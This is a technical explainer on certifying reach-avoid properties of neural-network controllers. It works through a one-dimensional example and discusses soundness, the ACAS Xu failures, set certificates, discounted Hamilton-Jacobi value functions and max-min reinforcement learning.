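# Certifying that a neural-network controller reaches its goal safely from a whole set of starting states

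## What is a reach-avoid guarantee?

A reach-avoid guarantee is a proof that a machine under automatic control will reach its goal without entering a forbidden state on the way, whatever disturbances occur within a stated bound. Control theorists have long studied this problem, and neural networks have made it harder. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous vehicles, aircraft collision avoidance, robotics, and the heating and cooling of buildings among the tasks in which neural networks now act as controllers. These networks often perform well in trials, but nobody can tell where a network will fail by inspecting its weights.

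A neural-network-controlled system is a loop. At each tick of a clock, sensors supply the machine's state, the network computes a control input from that state, and physics carries the machine to its next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

Here x is the state, the list of numbers that describe the machine, such as its position and speed, and u is the control input, such as an acceleration. The disturbance d covers everything else that affects the motion, such as wind, another vehicle, or an error in the model f. The controller, or policy, is the rule u = π(x) that turns a state into an input. Nobody knows d in advance, so the analyst assumes only that it stays within a bound estimated from past data or a physical model. If the real disturbance exceeds that bound, the guarantee no longer holds.

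Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, use drone racing as an example. One drone tries to overtake another on the way to a gate. The state has twelve numbers, a position and a velocity along three axes for each drone. The trailing drone can accelerate by at most 1 m/s² along each axis. Its rival flies straight for the gate, and the disturbance is an uncertainty of up to 0.1 m/s² in the rival's acceleration. The target set consists of the states that the trailing drone should reach, where it is ahead of the rival, faster than it, and within 0.3 m of the gate's centre line both sideways and vertically. The constraint set consists of the states in which the trailing drone must stay until it reaches the target set. It must keep inside a funnel that narrows towards the gate and avoid the air that the rival's propellers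 push down. To avoid that air, it must stay more than about 45 cm away horizontally when the drones are at equal height, and more than about 63 cm away when the rival is a metre higher.

### The definition, quantifier by quantifier

Let r(x) be a function that is positive exactly on the target set, and c(x) one that is positive exactly on the constraint set. Li and colleagues define the reach-avoid set as all starting states x(0) for which the following holds:

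there is a policy π such that, for every disturbance policy φ, there is a finite time T with r(x(T)) > 0, and c(x(t)) > 0 for all t from 0 to T.

"There is a policy" means that some controller succeeds, though it need not be the one on board. "For every disturbance policy" means that this same controller must handle every permitted disturbance, including one that depends on the current state and the input just applied. The claim therefore covers a gust that always arrives at the worst moment. *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a paper on a related property, uses the same order of quantifiers, with a single control policy that has to succeed against every disturbance policy.

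"There is a finite time" sets no deadline, and the arrival time may differ from one wind to another. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) distinguishes this infinite-horizon version from the finite-horizon one, in which the system must arrive within a prescribed time. The last clause requires the constraint to hold only from the start until the moment of arrival. Logicians express this with the operator "until", which the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains as one condition holding at all times until another becomes true.

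The true reach-avoid set contains every state from which some policy succeeds against every disturbance. The closed-loop reach-avoid set of a given controller contains the states from which that controller does so. It is always a subset of the true set, because the controller is itself a policy.

### A system small enough to check by hand

Li and colleagues also give an example with a single state variable:

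x(t+1) = 1.01x(t) + 0.01(u(t) + d(t)), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5

The target set is x < −1 and the constraint set is x > −2. The paper gives the true reach-avoid set as the open interval (−2, 0.5), and a few lines of arithmetic confirm it.

Without any input, the state drifts away from zero by 1% a step. The controller moves the state down to the target fastest by applying u = −1, and the worst disturbance is d = +0.5. Together they give x(t+1) = 1.01x(t) − 0.005. At x = 0.5 this equals 0.505 − 0.005 = 0.5, so the state stays where it is, and above 0.5 it climbs. Because u = −1 is the strongest downward input allowed, no controller can bring a state that starts at 0.5 or above to the target while d stays at +0.5.

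If the state x starts below 0.5, the gap g = 0.5 − x grows by exactly 1% a step under the worst disturbance and faster under any milder one. The gap eventually exceeds 1.5, which puts x below −1. This takes at most 111 steps from x = 0 and at most 504 from x = 0.49. The state cannot jump over the target and land below −2, because the largest downward step from −1 ends at −1.025. Starts between −2 and −1 are already in the target, with T = 0, and starts at −2 or below violate the constraint immediately. The guarantee therefore holds for starts in (−2, 0.5).

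The arrival time grows without bound as the start approaches 0.5, so a deadline shrinks the set of starts that have a guarantee. The system is guaranteed to arrive within N steps only from starts below 0.5 − 1.5/1.01ᴺ. For N = 100, the set is about (−2, −0.055).

A reach-avoid guarantee ends when the system reaches the target, which is reasonable for a drone that only has to pass a gate but less so for one that has to hover there. At x = −1.5, the system is in the target and meets the constraint, but its next state is −1.505 even with full upward control and no disturbance. Under the same conditions, the system sinks further at each step from any state below −1 and eventually passes −2. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that meeting the constraints now does not ensure meeting them later. *Winning a Won Game* treats the stricter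 reach-avoid-stay property, which requires the system to stay in the target after first entering it and to avoid failure states at all times. No starting state in the example has this property.

Authors define even the plain term "reach-avoid" differently. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) require a single time step at which every state reachable from the given start lies in the goal, whatever the disturbance was. They also require the system to avoid the unsafe states over the whole horizon, whether or not it has reached the goal. For example, from x = 0 with u = −1 throughout, the state takes 111 steps to reach the goal under d = +0.5. Under d = −0.5 it takes 52 steps, and by step 86 it has fallen below −2. So x = 0 satisfies the definition of Li and colleagues but, with this controller, fails the stricter one.

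### Two controllers for the same system

The calculation above uses the constant controller u = −1, so that controller's closed-loop reach-avoid set is all of (−2, 0.5). A neural network can represent this controller with all weights zero and a constant output of −1.

A control engineer who had never heard of the target might well choose something else, namely a controller that holds the state near zero:

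u = −clip(2x, −1, 1)

The clip function limits 2x to the range [−1, 1]. This stabilising controller is a network with two neurons, u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the dynamics become x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + 0.01d(t). The next state then has a magnitude of at most 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5, so it and every later state lie in [−0.5, 0.5].

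Such an interval is an invariant set, meaning that once the system is inside, it never leaves under the given controller. Here, that holds for every permitted disturbance. An invariant set within the constraint set guarantees safety for all time. It can also prevent the system from reaching the goal, as it does here, because a state that never leaves [−0.5, 0.5] never reaches −1.

Between −1 and −0.5, the outcome depends on the disturbance. The controller pushes upward with u = +1. With d = 0, a state that starts at −1 stays there, and one that starts above −1 rises. Under a constant d = −0.5, the state sinks from any start below −0.5 and reaches the target. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish between states that must reach a set and states that may reach it. A guarantee counts only the states that must reach the target, so these starts fail. Starts above 0.5 also fail, because with d =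 0 they never fall to −1. The closed-loop reach-avoid set of the stabilising controller is therefore (−2, −1), the states already in the target at the start.

| Start | Can some controller guarantee arrival? | Constant u = −1 | Stabilising controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | yes, already there | yes | yes |
| −0.75 | yes | yes, within 19 steps | no, arrives only under some disturbances |
| 0 | yes | yes, within 111 steps | no, never leaves [−0.5, 0.5] |
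| 0.5 | no | no | no |

The stabilising controller does a different job, so its failure at x = 0 does not mean that it is a bad controller or that the task is impossible from there.

### Approximations and soundness

Li and colleagues call direct numerical computation of the reach-avoid set infeasible for the twelve-dimensional drone problem. Practical methods return an approximation, and the direction of its error matters more than the size. An inner approximation lies within the exact set, so every start in it is good. An outer approximation contains the exact set, so it can be used to rule starts out, but it may include bad ones. In the example, (−2, 0.3) is an inner approximation, and (−2, 0.7) is an outer approximation that includes bad starts from 0.5 upward.

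For the states that a system may occupy later, an outer approximation is useful instead. It contains all of those states, so if the whole approximation lies in the target, the system is certain to be in the target. Proofs that a set of starting states is good often use an outer approximation of where the system may go to obtain an inner approximation of where it may start.

A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definition for a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a neural network and returns true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A method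 that certified (−2, 0.3) and returned "unknown" for the rest would be sound and of some use.

It is hard to test whether actual verification software is sound, because on difficult problems nobody knows the right answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes SoundnessBench, a benchmark that the developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed to address this. It contains properties that are false by construction, with counterexamples placed where they are hard to find with the usual search methods, so a verifier that reports such a property as proved has a bug.

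### Why simulating many starts is not enough

Wang and colleagues point out that running a controller from sampled starting states cannot establish that no trajectory from the whole set ends in a collision. Each run tests one starting state and one sequence of disturbances, and there are infinitely many of both, so even a million runs would leave most cases untested.

This gap matters in practice. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers compressed an early version of it into 45 neural networks that issue turn commands. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched backwards from collision states. They usually found a starting state from which the aircraft come too close within a minute of searching, even though they assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. They then simulated a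 hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters. For aircraft that begin at different heights and converge, a batch contained 0.07 near-collisions on average, or seven in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the batches showed no failure. For aircraft at the same height, the average was 17.07. Simulation also missed whole regions of failure. In the simulated near-collisions between converging aircraft, the aircraft under the networks' control never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a case at 964.

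Testing with random disturbances is misleading in the same way as testing with random starts. In the one-dimensional example, x = 0.6 is outside the true reach-avoid set. If the state starts there with u = −1, and a new d is drawn at each step, uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, the draws largely cancel out and the chance of failing to reach the target is below one in 10²⁷. But a constant d = +0.5, which the bound permits, keeps the state from ever reaching the target.

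Drawing conclusions about the starts between the samples requires a limit on how differently neighbouring starts can behave. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L·|a − b| for all a and b, which means its output changes by at most L per unit change in its input. For fixed u and d, the example's dynamics have the constant 1.01. Two trajectories that start 0.01 apart, under the same inputs and disturbances, are therefore at most 0.01 × 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 0.027, apart after 100 steps. If one is then inside the target by more than that distance, the other is inside too, as is the trajectory from every start in between. Manganaris and colleagues use this principle in a verification method that samples the starting states densely and relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant to cover the rest. If the true constant is larger than the estimate, the unsampled starts are no longer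 covered.

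## What does certifying a whole set claim?

A certificate for a set of starting states covers infinitely many starts with one finite calculation. Let E be such a set, R the true reach-avoid set, and R(π) the closed-loop reach-avoid set of π, the network on board. Let R̂ be a learned reach-avoid set, the states that a trained value network classifies as good without proof. An engineer who calls E "certified" might mean any of the following claims, only some of which justify a launch.

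| Claim | Meaning | In the one-dimensional example |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ ∈ R | some controller succeeds from the single state x₀ | true for x₀ = 0 |
| E ⊆ R | from every state of E, some controller succeeds | true for E = [−0.1, 0.1] |
| E ⊆ R(π) | the network on board succeeds from every state of E | for the same E, true with u = −1, false with the stabilising controller |
| E ⊆ R̂ | the value network marks every state of E as good | depends on how training went |

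Because R(π) lies within R, E ⊆ R(π) implies E ⊆ R. In turn, E ⊆ R implies x₀ ∈ R for any single x₀ in E. Neither implication holds in reverse. The claim E ⊆ R̂ doesn't imply any of the other claims or follow from any of them.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show the gap between E ⊆ R and E ⊆ R(π). Besides the drone race, they simulated a highway on which one car overtakes another while a third approaches from the opposite direction. They sampled starts from sets they had proved to lie in R, then ran networks trained by other reinforcement-learning methods from those starts. Depending on the method, the networks succeeded from 97% or 99% of the drone starts and from 89% to 95% of the highway starts. Suitable inputs had been proved to exist for every start, but the networks did not always produce them.

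The same gap affects the network used in the proof. Li and colleagues run their network once from the centre of E with the disturbance set to zero and record its inputs. They then prove that this fixed sequence brings every state of E safely to the target against every disturbance. In feedback, however, the network would compute different inputs from different states. Suppose that E = [−0.52, −0.48] in the one-dimensional example, and that the network outputs −1 at −0.5 and below, then climbs steeply to +1 at −0.49 and stays there. From the centre, −0.5, the state sinks and the recorded inputs are all −1. Those inputs put every state of E between −1.76 and −1.08 at step 48, so E ⊆ R. But from −0.48 the network in feedback applies +1, and the state rises at every step under any permitted disturbance. In Li and colleagues' tests, their network succeeded from every start they sampled in the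 certified sets. That is good evidence for E ⊆ R(π), but the certificate doesn't prove it.

The learned set R̂ supports a weaker claim. The same network succeeded from 88.9% of the starts sampled in R̂ in the drone race and 99.2% on the highway. The failures show that R̂ is not contained in R(π), but they don't show how much of R̂ lies outside R, since a better controller might have succeeded from the same starts. In the one-dimensional example, a value network whose output changes sign at 0.55 would mark the starts from 0.5 to 0.55 as good, although no controller can guarantee arrival from them. If the sign changed at 0.4 instead, the network would leave out the good starts from 0.4 to 0.5. The proof can also cover states outside R̂ because it uses the recorded inputs, not the value network's output.

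### Why a failed check is not a warning

A certified set E must be an inner approximation of R, because a single state outside R makes the claim E ⊆ R false. Certified sets can be combined, because the union of two subsets of R is also a subset of R. Li and colleagues cover the region of interest with small balls, test each one and keep those that pass. A rejected ball may contain states outside R, or it may lie inside R but the proof was too crude to show it.

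A failure to certify a controller reveals little about how well it works. In *Verification in the Loop* (2021), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden neurons to steer Van der Pol's oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, from a small square of starting states into a goal region. They then cut the square into pieces, kept the pieces for which they could prove success and cut the rest more finely. For one network, the proof covered only 60% of the square, yet in simulation the network succeeded from all 500 random starts across the whole square. A second network, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, got the verdict "unknown" and reached the goal from only 79% of the simulated starts.

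The outcome can also depend on the software, so an inconclusive result does not show that the controller is unsafe. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that verifies a fixed neural-network controller, and compares it with other tools on public benchmarks. CLIPPER certified a cruise-control system in half a second, while a tool called CROWN-Reach was inconclusive. On an attitude-control benchmark, CLIPPER and CROWN-Reach both succeeded, but a third tool, CORA, was inconclusive.

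A check can fail because its approximation is loose, because its time horizon ends before the slowest trajectory reaches the goal, or because the controller used in the proof is poor. It can also fail because E is slightly too large. In the example, the only bad start in [0, 0.5] is the right endpoint, so no sound method can certify the whole interval.

To refute E ⊆ R(π), it is enough to find one start in E and one permitted sequence of disturbances for which the network fails. Refuting x₀ ∈ R is harder, because the disturbance has to defeat every possible controller, as the constant d = +0.5 does from x = 0.5. A crash in simulation therefore shows that the network can fail from that start, but not that the task is impossible from there.

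### One arrival time or many

The definition of the reach-avoid set lists the start, the policy, the disturbance and the arrival time in that order, and each may depend on those before it. The claim E ⊆ R therefore allows a drone to follow one policy if it starts to the left of its rival and another if it starts to the right. This is harmless if the drone measures its position exactly. If the measurement shows only that the drone is somewhere in E, the drone needs one plan that works for all of E, which E ⊆ R does not guarantee. The recorded input sequence of Li and colleagues is such a plan. They therefore propose testing a ball of radius 0.1 around the measured state during flight, so that the guarantee still holds when the measurement is imperfect.

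Moving the arrival time to an earlier place makes the claim stronger. For a fixed controller there are three versions:

- for each start and each disturbance, there is a time at which the state is in the target;
- for each start, there is a time at which the state is in the target under every disturbance;
- there is one time at which the state is in the target from every start and under every disturbance.

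Each version implies the one above it. The closed-loop reach-avoid set uses the weakest, in which the time is chosen last. The CLIPPER paper defines the reach property by the middle version, but its sufficient condition uses the strongest, which requires a single step at which an outer approximation of all reachable states lies inside the goal. A system can therefore have the reach property and still fail this check. The certificates of Li and colleagues also require one common step.

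The one-dimensional example shows that this gap remains even when nothing is approximated. Apply u = −1 from x = 0 and write g = 1.01ᵗ. The constant disturbance −0.5 gives the lowest possible state at step t, and +0.5 gives the highest. The disturbance can also produce everything in between, so the exact reachable set is

[1.5 − 1.5g, 0.5 − 0.5g]

For the common-time check to pass, this interval must lie wholly inside (−2, −1) at some step.

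| Step | Lowest state | Highest state | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | −1.02 | −0.34 | the fastest trajectory has arrived |
| 70 | −1.51 | −0.50 | the interval has become wider than the strip from −2 to −1 |
| 86 | −2.03 | −0.68 | the fastest trajectory has passed −2 |
| 111 | −3.03 | −1.01 | the slowest trajectory has arrived |

The highest state falls below −1 only when g > 3, and the lowest stays above −2 only while g < 7/3, so no step meets both conditions. A sharper reachability tool would not help, because the intervals are already exact. Even so, every trajectory from x = 0 reaches the target safely, because those that later pass −2 have already completed the task.

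Repeating the calculation for other single starts shows that no start at or above −0.25 can pass the check, although all starts up to 0.5 are good. The check therefore loses a length of 0.75 from an interval of length 2.5. Working backwards from the goal gives the same loss. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines backward sets of states that are certain to be in the goal after exactly t steps. With (−2, −1) as the goal and u = −1, the set for t steps is (1.5 − 3.5/g, 0.5 − 1.5/g). It shrinks as t grows and is empty from t = 70.

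Splitting E closes part of the gap. Suppose there is no disturbance and E = [−0.9, 0]. The start at −0.9 reaches the target at step 6 and passes −2 at step 46, before the start at 0 arrives at step 70, so E has no common time. If the analyst cuts E at −0.45, the whole left half is in the target at step 40 and the whole right half at step 70. E is then certified if the check on each half ends at that half's arrival time. With the disturbance restored, splitting the starts cannot help at x = 0, because that single start already has no common time.

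It helps to stop following a trajectory once it reaches the target. At each step, the analyst deletes the part of the reachable set that lies in the target and propagates only the remainder. In the example, the remainder never contains a state below −1, so its successors never fall below −1.025, and nothing remains after 111 steps. This proves that x = 0 is good for u = −1.

A different controller can also pass the original check. It sets the input to −1 while the state is above −1.2, and to +1 once the state is at −1.2 or below. Trajectories that reach −1.2 early then fall more slowly, and the later ones catch up. At step 111 every trajectory from x = 0 lies between −1.71 and −1.00, inside the target. The common-time check therefore favours controllers that keep the state in the target for longer, even though the reach-avoid property doesn't require this.

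A certificate can also omit arrival times. *Controlled Reach-avoid Set Computation for Discrete-time Polynomial Systems via Convex Optimization* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives such a condition for systems without disturbances, adapted from earlier work on systems with them. The analyst looks for a continuous, bounded function v that is zero or negative outside the constraint set. At every permitted state outside the target, some input must make the next value of v at least λ times the present one, for a fixed λ > 1. Every permitted state with v > 0 then belongs to the reach-avoid set. From such a state, those inputs keep v growing until the system reaches the target, which must happen because v is bounded. The system cannot leave the constraint set on the way, because v would have to drop to zero or below.

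To cover disturbances in the running example, the growth condition must hold for every permitted d. Let v(x) = 0.5 − x between −1.025 and 0.5, and v = 0 above 0.5. Below −1.025, v falls linearly to zero at −2 and stays there. With u = −1, the condition holds for λ = 1.01 because the gap 0.5 − x grows by at least 1% a step. This single function certifies all of (−2, 0.5), the exact reach-avoid set, including the starts near 0.5 that take hundreds of steps. For a larger system, the difficulty is finding v.

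### Were Li and colleagues the first?

Any proof that a network π succeeds from every state in a set E also proves that E lies in the true reach-avoid set R, because E ⊆ R(π) implies E ⊆ R. Li and colleagues state that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first work to certify whether a set of initial states lies within R. Taken literally, this is wrong, because earlier proofs that a network succeeds from a whole set had already done so. They distinguish their work from existing set-based methods, which verify regions of attraction, forward reachable sets or barrier certificates.

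Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) had done that four years earlier in *Reach-SDP*. They check whether all states reachable from a given set are in the goal at step N and outside the forbidden states at every step up to N. In one example, a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons controls a system with a position and a velocity. They proved that from every starting position between 2.5 and 3 and every starting velocity between −0.25 and 0.25, both values are within 0.25 of zero after six steps and stay within their limits along the way. They also verified a six-dimensional quadrotor model over one second of flight. Their dynamics are linear and contain no unknown disturbance, but Li and colleagues' definition allows a disturbance set that contains only zero. Li and colleagues correctly cite *Reach-SDP* as a method for forward reachable sets, but it also provides a reach-avoid guarantee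 for a whole set.

*Verification in the Loop*, a second precedent, addresses the problem of finding both a controller and a set of starting states such that the reach-avoid property holds from every state in the set. The oscillator experiment solved this problem for a nonlinear system, again without an outside disturbance.

A third line of work does not involve neural networks. Wu and colleagues, who published after Li and colleagues, describe earlier inner approximations for systems with polynomial dynamics. A 2020 method covers systems without a control input, and a 2022 method covers sets from which the system arrives safely whatever the disturbance. They say they know of no earlier method designed for discrete-time polynomial systems in which a controller can choose its input. If they are right, inner approximations of R itself, rather than of the set for one fixed controller, were still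 rare.

Li and colleagues make a narrower claim in their introduction, that theirs is the first method for learning reach-avoid sets of high-dimensional nonlinear systems with deterministic assurances. None of these precedents contradicts that version. *Reach-SDP* starts from a finished network and linear dynamics, the examples in *Verification in the Loop* have two state variables, and the polynomial methods do not start from a learned policy. Li and colleagues combine a learned policy, a bounded disturbance and a proof for whole sets in ten and twelve dimensions. Only the ten-dimensional highway problem supports the word "nonlinear", because the twelve-dimensional drone model has linear dynamics and nonlinear constraints. The claim is plausible in that sense, although a handful of precedents cannot rule out an earlier method.

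## How is a reach-avoid set computed or learned?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state a numerical value, which is positive exactly when the state belongs to the reach-avoid set. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, describe the method as a game in which the control is chosen to raise a score and the disturbance to lower it. A state's value is the highest score the control can guarantee from that state against the worst disturbance.

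In a reach-avoid problem, the score has to reflect both arrival and safety. With r and c as the functions that mark the target set and the constraint set, the reach-avoid measure of a trajectory at time t is the smaller of the target reward at t and the worst constraint value up to t:

g(t) = min{ r(x(t)), min c(x(τ)) over τ = 0, …, t }

It is positive exactly when the trajectory is in the target at time t and has met the constraint at every step until then. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a good stretch can make up for a violation. Here nothing can. The value function is then

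V(x) = max over π, min over φ, of sup g(t) over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where "sup" is the highest level that g(t) reaches or approaches.

For the one-dimensional example, Li and colleagues use r(x) = −(x + 1) and c(x) = x + 2, both limited to the range from −10 to 10. From x = 0, the control can bring the state close to −1.5, where r and c both equal 0.5, so V(0) is about 0.5. At x = 0.5, the worst disturbance keeps the state there, so r stays at −1.5. The value therefore drops from about 0.5 to −1.5 at the edge of the set.

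Nobody has to examine whole trajectories to find V. Dynamic programming uses the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states one step later:

V(x) = min{ c(x), max{ r(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

The control u is chosen first, and the disturbance d can depend on it. The inner max{…} takes the larger of the reward for stopping now and the value of continuing, and the outer min{…} applies the constraint at the current state. The calculation starts from min{r(x), c(x)}, the score for stopping immediately, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. After N passes, the function is positive exactly at the starting states from which arrival within N steps is guaranteed. In the example, the upper end of this set moves from −1 to −0.055 after 100 passes and approaches 0.5 with further passes. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses a similar recursion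 for systems that only have to stay safe. In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

### From grids to networks

A computer cannot update infinitely many states, so classical solvers store the value on a grid. With 100 points per axis, a system with three state variables needs a million cells. The twelve-dimensional drone race needs 10²⁴ cells, which would take up about four trillion terabytes at four bytes per cell. Even with ten points per axis, the race would need 10¹² cells.

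Computing a reach-avoid set on an ordinary grid doesn't give a proof, even in low dimensions. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) points out that the usual solvers become exact only as the grid spacing approaches zero. At any finite spacing, the computed set may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the true set.

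DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network built from sine functions. Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. According to *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), the computational resources required depend on how complicated the set is, not on the number of state variables. DeepReach uses a fixed time horizon. Reinforcement learning can avoid one by training a network on the Bellman equation, but this is safe only if the equation has a single solution.

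### An equation with a wrong solution

The undiscounted Bellman equation can have several solutions, and Li and colleagues plot a wrong one for their one-dimensional example. To see how one can arise, suppose that V(x) = c(x) for all x ≥ −0.5, so V(1) = 3. From x = 1 with u = +1, the next state is at least 1.015 for any disturbance, so its value is at least 3.015. The right-hand side of the equation is then min{3, max{−2, at least 3.015}} = 3, and the equation holds at x = 1. The same argument works for all x ≥ −0.5, and V can be extended below −0.5 so that the equation holds there too. The resulting function is positive for all x > −2, although no controller can guarantee reaching the goal from x ≥ 0.5.

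The equation only requires the values at successive steps to agree, so it also allows wrong solutions in which a state counts as reaching the goal even though it never arrives. Dynamic programming avoids these solutions when it starts from min{r, c} but converges to one if it starts from c. A network starts from random weights, so its training isn't guaranteed to avoid them.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to the equation, which gives it a single solution. The set of states where this solution is positive is an inner approximation of the true reach-avoid set, and it tightens as γ approaches 1. Users therefore solve the equation repeatedly, raising γ each time.

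Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the discount into the score itself. The group's 2024 paper calls the resulting value function new, but it is essentially the 2022 function. The discounted measure is

g_γ(t) = min{ γᵗ r(x(t)), min γ^τ c(x(τ)) over τ = 0, …, t }

Multiplying a number by a positive factor does not change its sign, so g_γ(t) is positive exactly when g(t) is. The states with V_γ(x) > 0 therefore form the exact reach-avoid set for every γ between 0 and 1, and there is no need for a sequence of rising discount factors. Li and colleagues estimate that their approach in theory takes 1/N of the time the older approach needs to solve N equations.

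The new Bellman operator, the rule that turns one candidate function into the next, is

B[V](x) = min{ c(x), max{ r(x), γ · max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

The update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two functions closer together. If they differ by at most e at every state, their updates differ by at most γe, because the next state's value is multiplied by γ and max and min cannot enlarge a difference. There can be only one solution, because the update would leave two solutions unchanged but also shrink any difference between them. With γ = 0.95, the distance to the true V_γ falls by a factor of at least 1,000 in 135 passes from any bounded starting function. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves uniqueness and contraction for a continuous-time counterpart.

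### What the discount factor does to the value

Discounting also removes the jump at the edge of the set. If L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, two trajectories that start δ apart are at most L_fᵗ·δ apart after t steps under the same inputs and disturbances. The discount multiplies the resulting difference in score by γᵗ, so that difference is at most (γL_f)ᵗ·δ times the Lipschitz constant of r or c. If γL_f < 1, (γL_f)ᵗ never exceeds 1, so V_γ is Lipschitz continuous with the larger of the constants of r and c. In the example, L_f = 1.01, so the condition is γ < 0.9901.

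In the one-dimensional system, ignoring rounding to whole steps, V_γ is proportional to (0.5 − x)^α just below 0.5, with α = −ln γ / ln 1.01. When γ is above 0.9901, α is below 1 and V_γ becomes infinitely steep at the edge, but when γ is much smaller, V_γ is almost flat there.

| Discount factor | V at x = 0 | V at x = 0.49 | V at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻³⁶ | below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 0 |
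| 0.95 | 0.0004 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0 |
| none | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | −1.5 |

All the discounted rows have the correct sign, but no network could learn to tell 7 × 10⁻¹³ from zero. The problem also affects grid-based methods. In a two-dimensional test in 2022, Li and colleagues found that the computed set varied somewhat with γ, and they suspected that small powers of γ had become hard to distinguish from zero.

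A small γ has the advantage of favouring policies that arrive quickly. With γ = 0.95, arriving ten steps later at the same reward lowers the score by 40%. In their 2024 drone and highway experiments, Li and colleagues found that a small γ gave faster arrivals but smaller learned sets, while a large γ could make the value function discontinuous and training unstable. They chose 0.95, which is a mild discount for their tasks. The proofs cover 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the cars, after which 46% and 21% of the reward remain. The same γ is a poor choice for the one-dimensional system, which needs 111 steps from x = 0.

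### Training with an opponent

To learn V_γ, Li and colleagues use max-min DDPG, a version of deep deterministic policy gradient. This reinforcement-learning method trains policies that give one definite output for each state. Three networks learn together:

- The control network π(x) proposes an input.
- The disturbance network φ(x, π(x)) proposes the reply that should do most harm.
- The critic Q(x, u, d) estimates the value of x if the first input is u and the first disturbance is d.

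The learned value is V_θ(x) = Q(x, π(x), φ(x, π(x))), where θ stands for all the weights. Training alternates between the networks on states drawn from a sampling distribution. It adjusts the control network to raise Q, the disturbance network to lower Q, and the critic to reduce the critic loss, which is the average of (V_θ(x) − B[V_θ](x))² over the sampled states. The states with V_θ(x) > 0 form the learned reach-avoid set.

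Errors in the two policies have opposite effects. If the control network in the example always outputs 0 instead of −1, while the disturbance network correctly outputs +0.5, the state sinks to the target only from starts below −0.5, so the learned set is too small. If instead the control network is correct and the disturbance network outputs 0, the state sinks to the target from every start below 1. A critic trained with this disturbance network can fit its data perfectly and still learn a set that is too large, because it wrongly marks the starts from 0.5 to 1 as good.

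### Why a small training error is not a proof

If training reached the exact solution, the learned set would be the true reach-avoid set. Li and colleagues say that in practice DDPG often stops at a suboptimal solution with a near-zero critic loss. A near-zero loss therefore doesn't prove that the learned set is correct, and imperfect sampling is not the only reason.

A critic that learns the exact V_γ plus 0.001 everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation to within 0.001 at every state, so its loss is at most one in a million. V_γ is exactly 0 at every x ≥ 0.5, because the scores there are negative and discounting brings them ever closer to zero as t grows. The added 0.001 makes these values positive, so the learned set becomes x > −2.001 instead of (−2, 0.5). In any system with states from which the control can stay safe indefinitely but cannot guarantee arrival, an error too small to notice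 in the loss can add all of those states to the learned set.

A bound on the error at every state would help, unlike an average over samples. If |V_θ(x) − B[V_θ](x)| ≤ ε everywhere, then by the contraction property V_θ is within ε/(1 − γ) of the true V_γ, and subtracting that amount from V_θ gives a sound inner approximation of the reach-avoid set. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.95, the correction is 0.02. Even if V_θ were exact, subtracting 0.02 would discard every start above about −0.56, which is most of the region outside the target.

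Learning a deliberately low value is a precaution that takes less computation. In 2022, Li and colleagues added a penalty λ for this purpose. At the exact solution, the learned value is at least λ below V_γ, so the learned set lies inside the true one. On a six-dimensional problem with three carts, 85.4% of 1,000 sampled starts succeeded without the penalty and 91.3% with the largest one, while the learned set shrank by 17.5% in volume. The remaining failures show that a guarantee for the exact solution doesn't hold for a trained network.

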